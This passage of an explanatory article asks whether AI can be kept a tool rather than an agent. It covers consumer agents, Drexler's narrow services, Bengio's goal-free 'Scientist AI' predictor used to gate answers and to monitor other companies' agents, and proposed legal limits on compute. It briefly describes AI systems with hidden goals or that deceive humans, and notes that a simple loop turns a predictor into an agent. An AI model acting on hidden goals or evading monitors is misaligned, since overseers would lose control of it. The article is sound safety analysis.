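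Consumer products are better evidence for the economic argument. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and extended them to its $20-a-month subscribers in December. Fortune reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any account the user connects. Meta has a competing agent called Muse. CNA reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in six weeks. But having an account doesn't mean a user lets the agent spend money unsupervised, and neither company's figures show how often users keep approval switched on.

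Karnofsky was right that a very capable AI could work as an adviser, as the chatbots of 2023 did, but he wrongly expected companies to keep it in that role. Gwern correctly predicted that they would move toward systems that act, though the evidence for his economic reason is stronger than the evidence that acting makes a system more intelligent.

### Dividing up the work

Some researchers still think AI can remain a tool, but they no longer expect this to happen by default. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that people could get everything they want from superintelligence through a large collection of AI services. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. Some services could develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own progress without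 any single system having long-term goals.

Gwern summarizes Drexler's economic claim as a prediction that narrow tools will win despite the advantages of agency. The main objection is that a general system may do better than a set of specialized ones, and that services working together may behave like an agent even if no single service is one. So far, general models have done better in the market. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 23 categories of work, and the companies that make those agents don't build a separate model for each category. Drexler's idea has held up better in the design of harnesses, where engineers can give each part of a job its own permissions and time limit.

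### An AI without goals

Bengio and colleagues want to change the model itself. They argue that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only output would be the probability that a statement is true.

Its training would differ from a chatbot's in two ways. Software would first sort the training text so that a sentence such as "this drug is safe" is recorded as something somebody said, and the system has to estimate whether it is true. The training would also never reward an answer for what happens after the system gives it. LawZero illustrates the risk of such rewards with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to make the prediction come true. A system trained without such rewards should have no reason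 to act this way.

Ordinary code around the predictor would determine whether to release each answer. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. The code then uses the predictor to estimate how likely harm is if the user sees that answer and if the user doesn't. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the system gives no prediction.

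Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could turn this predictor back into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly prompt it to predict an agent's next step toward a goal, carry out that step and feed back the result. A harness already runs essentially this loop. The researchers propose using the predictor to block dangerous requests, but say laws and security measures would also be necessary.

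The predictor could also check the actions of other companies' agents. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio thinks it would have to be at least as smart as the agents it monitors, and so would need resources on the same scale as the leading models. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The leading AI companies spend far more.

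The main progress since then has been theoretical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals. They reason that such harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. As a simplified example, suppose a disaster requires the predictor to underestimate the danger 20 times in a row, with a one-in-ten chance each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. But if a single misunderstanding could cause all of them, the chance could be as high as one in ten. The proof therefore relies heavily on the assumption that nothing in training pushes the errors in the same direction.

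Bengio and colleagues describe what the text-sorting software must achieve but don't provide a finished version. Their result also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the result doesn't by itself cover agents built on top of the predictor, and that the organization is now researching such agents. This research is consistent with its plan to put any agency in code that people can inspect. It also suggests that even people working to design a pure adviser don't consider one enough.

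### Limits set by law

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, wants governments to keep AI a tool by law. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that people could still have powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI models, and strict liability for companies whose systems combine all three.

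The limits on computing power would be easier to enforce than a ban on "agents", which would depend on a disputed definition. But the limits would control autonomy only indirectly. A company can add a harness to an existing model without further training, and better algorithms can get more ability out of the same computing power. Countries that adopted the limits would also worry about those that didn't. In 2012 Karnofsky considered the possibility that people would build agents in a race for power, and he proposed security measures to stop them. Aguirre's proposal is a more detailed answer to the same problem, but the United States has not adopted such limits.

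Besides advocating a safer design, Bengio called on companies, governments and AI laboratory staff in a 2026 CBS News interview to stop developing ever more capable systems. There would be less need to stop if developers were certain to adopt a safer design on its merits.

### Who can keep it a tool?

The same route calculation can advise a driver or steer a self-driving car, so whether an AI is a tool in Karnofsky's sense depends mainly on the product built around it. An email assistant that can only draft replies is a tool in this sense, even if it keeps notes and its behaviour changes every week. If its owner lets it send the replies, it becomes an agent without any change to its model.

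The technology still matters, because approval means little if the person can't understand what they are approving, or if training has slanted the AI's explanation. Scientist AI is an attempt to solve that problem. But one company's restraint doesn't bind its competitors, and customers may prefer a product that asks for their approval less often, so keeping AI a tool across a whole market takes rules.

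Since Ruth can't properly check 60 messages a day, such rules should require approval only for actions that would significantly harm other people or be hard to undo. An assistant could then arrange meetings as an agent but remain a tool for actions that need approval.
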